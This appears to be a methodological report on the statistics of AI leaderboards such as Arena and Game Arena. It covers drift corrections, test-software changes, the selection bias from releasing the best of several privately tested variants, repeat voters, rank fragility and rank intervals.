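Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction on their voting data. For each of the most frequently judged fixed models, they measured the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from pairs that did not include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points a month.

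The correction worked because the change in voters' standards affected nearly all models alike. A shift from English to Russian prompts helps some models and hurts others, so the operator cannot use a reference model's results to work out how much to adjust each of the others. The operator would need to compare models separately on each kind of prompt and combine the results using a constant mix of prompt types.

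### Game Arena's growth from 23 to 39 models

Game Arena provides a real test of several of these changes. Plomecka and colleagues compared its 23-model leaderboard with a later 39-model leaderboard from November 2026. Fifteen of the original 23 models had not changed. The other eight had the same weights but played through an updated version of the test software, which connects a model to the game.

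The 15 unchanged models kept almost the same order. Only 2 of their 105 pairs swapped (Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.962), and no model moved more than one place among the 15. The operators kept 28,573 earlier matches between these models. The scheduler, which schedules more matches when a pair's order is uncertain, added only 2,081 between them, or 1.76% of the 118,442 new matches.

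When Plomecka and colleagues compared all 23 names, tau was only 0.731. Of the 253 pairs, 34 swapped order, and one model moved eight places. All eight models with the new software gained between 21 and 101 Elo points, with an average gain of 66. The older software had presumably held them back. The operators replaced 35,522 earlier matches, more than half of the original record, with 34,725 new ones. If they had combined results from both versions under one name, each score would have been a blend of the two.

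The 16 newcomers arrived in six groups, and the order of the models already present changed most when the software did:

| What changed | Kendall's tau for models already present | Largest change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 new models | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1 new model | 0.993 | 1 |
| 8 new models and the new test software | 0.889 | 5 |
| 1 new model | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1 new model | 0.977 | 3 |
| 3 new models | 0.981 | 2 |

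Game Arena also had to keep scores comparable between leaderboards. On the first leaderboard, the operators set the weakest model's score to zero. By November that model had gained 95 points from the new software, and GPT-6 Luna, a new entrant, was the weakest. Setting Luna's score to zero would have lowered every score by 78 points, so the operators instead held the average score of the 15 unchanged models constant.

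Individual scores still changed. GPT-5.5, the original leader, fell from 311 to 284, although neither the model nor its software had changed. The margins of error on the two scores do not overlap. The drop probably occurred because no single score fits all ten games, so the best overall fit depends on the opponents. Adding stronger models leaves the estimated gaps between unchanged models unbiased only when a single strength per model describes the results well.

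The small number of repeat matches is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the scheduler rarely replayed pairs whose order had looked clear. If a company changed a hosted model without announcing it, and the model's rank already seemed settled, the scheduler could keep using its old results. To detect such changes, the operators would have to replay some settled pairs at regular intervals, even when the scheduler would otherwise skip them.

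## Selected entrants and votes that are not independent

In the tournament simulations, each player entered once and matches were independent. Both conditions can fail in an arena, because a company can test many versions of a model and release only one, and a single user can cast many votes.

### Releasing the best of several variants

Arena's current policy lets a developer test several variants of an unreleased model under anonymous labels, receive the results privately, and withdraw a variant during testing. The leaderboard lists only publicly available models, so readers don't see the scores of variants the developer drops.

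Suppose a company tests ten identical copies of a model, and each copy's score has a standard error of 10 Elo points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. If the company releases the top-scoring copy, its score will therefore be about 15 points too high on average. The excess grows slowly with the number of copies. It is about 6 points with two copies, 20 with 27 and 22 with 50.

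The bias is smaller when the variants differ in quality, because a high score is then partly a sign of a better model. With ten variants and the same standard error, the released variant's average lead over the typical variant breaks down as follows:

| Standard deviation of the variants' true strengths | Measured lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
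| 20 | 34 | 28 | 7 |
| 40 | 63 | 60 | 4 |

Arena draws the same distinction in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, and argues that one purpose of a benchmark is to help select the best model. This justifies the real part of the lead, but luck still inflates the published score.

This selection also inflates the top score, though less, when every company enters only one model. If the ten best models were equally strong and each score had a standard error of 3 points, the leader's score would be about 5 points too high on average.

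### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing a model that took second place. To see how much luck could contribute, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, in March 2025. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of about ±21 points, and four other models ranked between them.

Arena replied that the intervals overlap, so the gap is within the expected noise. This is correct, since two identical copies with those margins would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But Cohere could have released the copy that scored 1069 and gained four places without improving the model.

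The researchers also submitted two different variants of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models ranked between them. Identical models would differ by that much only about 3% of the time, so part of the gap probably reflected a real difference between the variants.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice, but their preprint reports the gain inconsistently. The summary of findings reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. Testing more variants can't lower the expected highest score, so the two results can't come from the same simulation. The abstract of the later conference version doesn't give the gain in points. The size of the gain depends mainly on how much the variants' scores differ. A 100-point gain from ten variants requires a standard deviation of 65 points, and a 50-point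 gain from 20 requires 27.

In Arena's own simulation with identical variants, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A score from 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so in theory the best of 50 identical copies would score 14 points too high, or 12 if 30% of votes were ties. Eleven points is far below 100, but it was the gap between second and third place on the November leaderboard.

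### Fresh votes after release

Votes cast after the company has chosen its variant are not affected by this selection, so they dilute the bias. If the old votes stay in the fit, adding 3,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones halves the bias, and adding 27,000 cuts it to a tenth. The margin of error shrinks more slowly, by 29% in the first case and 68% in the second. Arena is therefore right that the bias disappears in the long run, but a model's first published score can include all of it.

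In its 2025 reply, Arena planned to mark a score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes, but only if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. A company that tested exactly ten identical copies, with 2,000 votes on each, would have avoided the label even though its score would have been about 12 points too high.

The current policy closes that gap by marking every score from anonymous testing as preliminary. But it doesn't specify how many fresh votes are needed to remove the label, and the label warns readers without correcting the score. Fitting the score to fresh votes alone would remove the bias immediately but widen the margin of error. The policy doesn't specify whether Arena does this.

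The software developer Simon Willison argued that keeping the other variants' scores private encourages companies to game the leaderboard and hides how well they build useful models. Collecting fresh votes doesn't address this objection.

Repeated entries can also give a company more data because Arena shares conversations from pre-release tests with developers. Singh and colleagues found that training on arena data improved a model's performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a benchmark of arena-style prompts. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the figure does not show how human voters would judge the model. Any such gain would be real on the arena's prompts but might not extend to other uses.

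Tournament organisers usually limit how many players a club or country can enter. In a 32-player knockout between equal players, a club with ten entries would win 31% of the time, though everyone would see the results of all ten players.

### Several votes from one person

Ten votes from one user may provide less information than ten votes from different people, because the same taste, such as a liking for long answers, can influence all of them. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which the variance increases:

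design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r.

Here m is the number of votes per user, and r is the correlation between two votes by the same user after allowing for the models' strengths. With ten votes per user and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The margins of error should then be √1.9 ≈ 1.38 times as wide as the usual formula gives, and a hundred votes would contain as much information as about 53 independent ones.

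Game Arena's scheduler counted each team result four times, which is an extreme version of this error (m = 4, r = 1, design effect = 4).

When a few users cast most of the votes, the average number of votes per user can understate how wide the margins of error should be. Suppose nine users cast one vote each and a tenth casts 91. The average is ten votes per user, but the formula needs the average weighted by votes, which is about 83. With a correlation of 0.1 between votes from the same user, the margins should be about three times as wide as they would be if the votes were independent.

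Random pairing limits the effect of repeat voting in an arena. The 38% figure applies if all ten of a user's votes concern the same models. The error in one model's score depends mainly on how often the same person judges that model. If a model appears in 2% of battles, a user with ten votes rarely sees it twice, and the design effect for its score is 1 + 9 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1.018, which widens the margin by less than 1%. For a model in 34% of battles, the highest daily rate that Singh and colleagues measured in 2025, the margin should be 14% wider. Very active users remain a problem, because someone who casts 1,000 votes judges even a model shown in 2% of battles about 20 times.

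Some published methods account for repeat voters. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes an arena for AI agents that operate computers. Its intervals come from a sandwich estimate that groups votes by judge. Three people judge a random share of the battles so that the operators can measure how often judges agree. The paper demonstrates its methods on 211 illustrative votes, so it can't show how much wider the intervals would be on real data.

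*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena compar:IA, calculates its main intervals by resampling individual battles 1,000 times. It acknowledges that this method treats battles as independent and cannot account for users who vote more than once. The study also resamples whole weeks, which tests for changes over time but does not replace grouping votes by user.

The margins of error at the top of Arena's November leaderboard match those given by the formula for independent votes, so they seem to include little or no allowance for repeat voters.

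### How few votes can change a rank

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores. Refitting confirms each change the method reports, but the method can miss a smaller set of votes that would have the same effect.

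| Data | Votes or matches | Removals that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

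Both Chatbot Arena votes were surprising losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, it overtook GPT-4-0125-preview.

This mainly shows that the top two models were almost level, which was already clear from their margins of error. For a model with 4,000 battles, removing one such loss raises its score by only about 0.2 Elo points, while its margin of error is about ±11.

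The percentages also make large data sets look more fragile than they are. If A leads B by two standard errors, the evidence that A is better is equally strong however many battles there are, but the share of the data that must be removed to level the score shrinks as the number of battles grows. In 100 battles, the score is 60–40, and levelling it requires removing 20 of A's wins, or 20% of the data. In 10,000 battles, the score is 5,100–4,900, and removing 2% is enough. In a million, 0.2% is enough.

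This helps explain why the three smallest data sets in the table look the most robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's expert judges and carefully designed questions made it robust, which may also be true.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also tested reversed and added votes. In the same Chatbot Arena data, reversing three votes or removing five changed the leader. Putting the lower-ranked model's whole interval above the higher-ranked model's took, on average, 13 times as many changes as swapping their ranks. For the models in 22nd and 23rd place, for example, the number of removals rose from 2 to 19.

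Reversing 30 carefully chosen votes lowered Kendall's tau to about 0.985, which corresponds to about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models swapping order. Changing 30 votes at random had much less effect, leaving tau close to 1. Removing one influential model and all its battles, as an arena might after retiring it, moved 28 other models by up to ten places.

People who deliberately cast false votes can exploit this sensitivity, so researchers have proposed defences such as user authentication, rate limits and checks for suspicious voting. Careless voters can also affect ranks. Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

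Tournaments can be even more sensitive to a single result. Reversing the final of a 32-player knockout, one match of 31, always changes the champion. Players also collude, for example when two chess players agree on a draw that suits both. But the format fixes the number of matches in advance, so neither an organiser nor a player can keep adding results until the order changes.

### Turning margins into ranks

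A range of ranks can be wrong even when the margins of error on the scores are right. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, build such ranges by testing each model against every other. If three models are significantly better than a given model and five are significantly worse, its rank can be no higher than fourth and no lower than sixth from the bottom.

Testing one model against 299 others will produce some false differences by chance, so Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. To be 95% sure of the whole range, they allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With 299 comparisons, the clearest difference must have a p-value below 0.025/299, the next one below 0.025/298, and so on until a difference misses its threshold.

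In their simulations, when some models were tied, these ranges contained the true ranks 98.4% of the time. Ranges found by resampling the data and reranking the models did so only 66.1% of the time, although they reached 98.4% when no models were tied. If five models tie for first, each one's range should run from 1 to 5. But luck puts one of them ahead in the original data, and that model then also leads in many of the resampled copies.

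Neuhof and Benjamini designed the method for benchmarks, but it also works for arena votes. On Arena's November leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5's best possible rank was third. Its gap to Gemini 4 Carbon was 19 points, or about 3.2 standard errors if the errors in the two scores are independent. With 300 models, Holm's correction requires a gap of about 3.8 standard errors, so Claude Opus 5.5's range would start at second place or higher.

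When LMSYS tested its intervals in 2024, it corrected them for multiple comparisons, and they covered the true values every time, which suggests that they were wider than necessary. The November margins match the formula without the correction, so they are better suited to comparing two particular models than to finding a model's place among 300.

### What better pairing can fix

More direct battles help most when two models are closely related. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) fits Chatbot Arena's 2024 votes with a statistical model in which a score gap counts for more between related AI models. A gap between two versions of the same model counts 1.37 times as much as the same gap between unrelated models. A plain Bradley-Terry fit therefore underestimates how often the better version wins.

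The study simulated how a company could find out whether a new version beats the old one. The new version either played unrelated opponents or met its predecessor directly. These are the typical errors in its estimated win rate against the old version, in percentage points:

| Votes | Other opponents, plain fit | Other opponents, corrected fit | Direct battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
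| 300 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

With the plain fit, collecting 30 times as many votes only halves the error, because about 2.5 points of the error are bias. Direct battles or a corrected fit can remove that bias, and direct battles are also more precise. The simulation favours the corrected fit by assuming that the multiplier is known exactly. For the leaderboard as a whole, allowing for related models when choosing pairs would save only about 2.5% of votes.

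Better pairing can also reduce the uncertainty behind near-ties. Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose 12 extra battles for each of several models, based on how much each battle would narrow the model's margin. On average, this narrowed margins more than a rule like Chatbot Arena's 2024 active sampling, and much more than random choice, though 12 battles changed the margins by less than 1%. A site could limit the effect of repeat voters by avoiding showing a user the same model many times.

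No pairing rule can stop a company from releasing the variant whose score benefited most from luck. Better pairing during private tests reduces this bias by making each variant's score more precise, but halving the bias through precision alone takes about four times as many votes on every variant. Rescoring with fresh votes takes fewer, because only the released model has to be rescored.

Pairing also has no effect on who votes. If a small group casts most of the votes, the ranking will mostly reflect that group's taste, however evenly the site distributes the battles.
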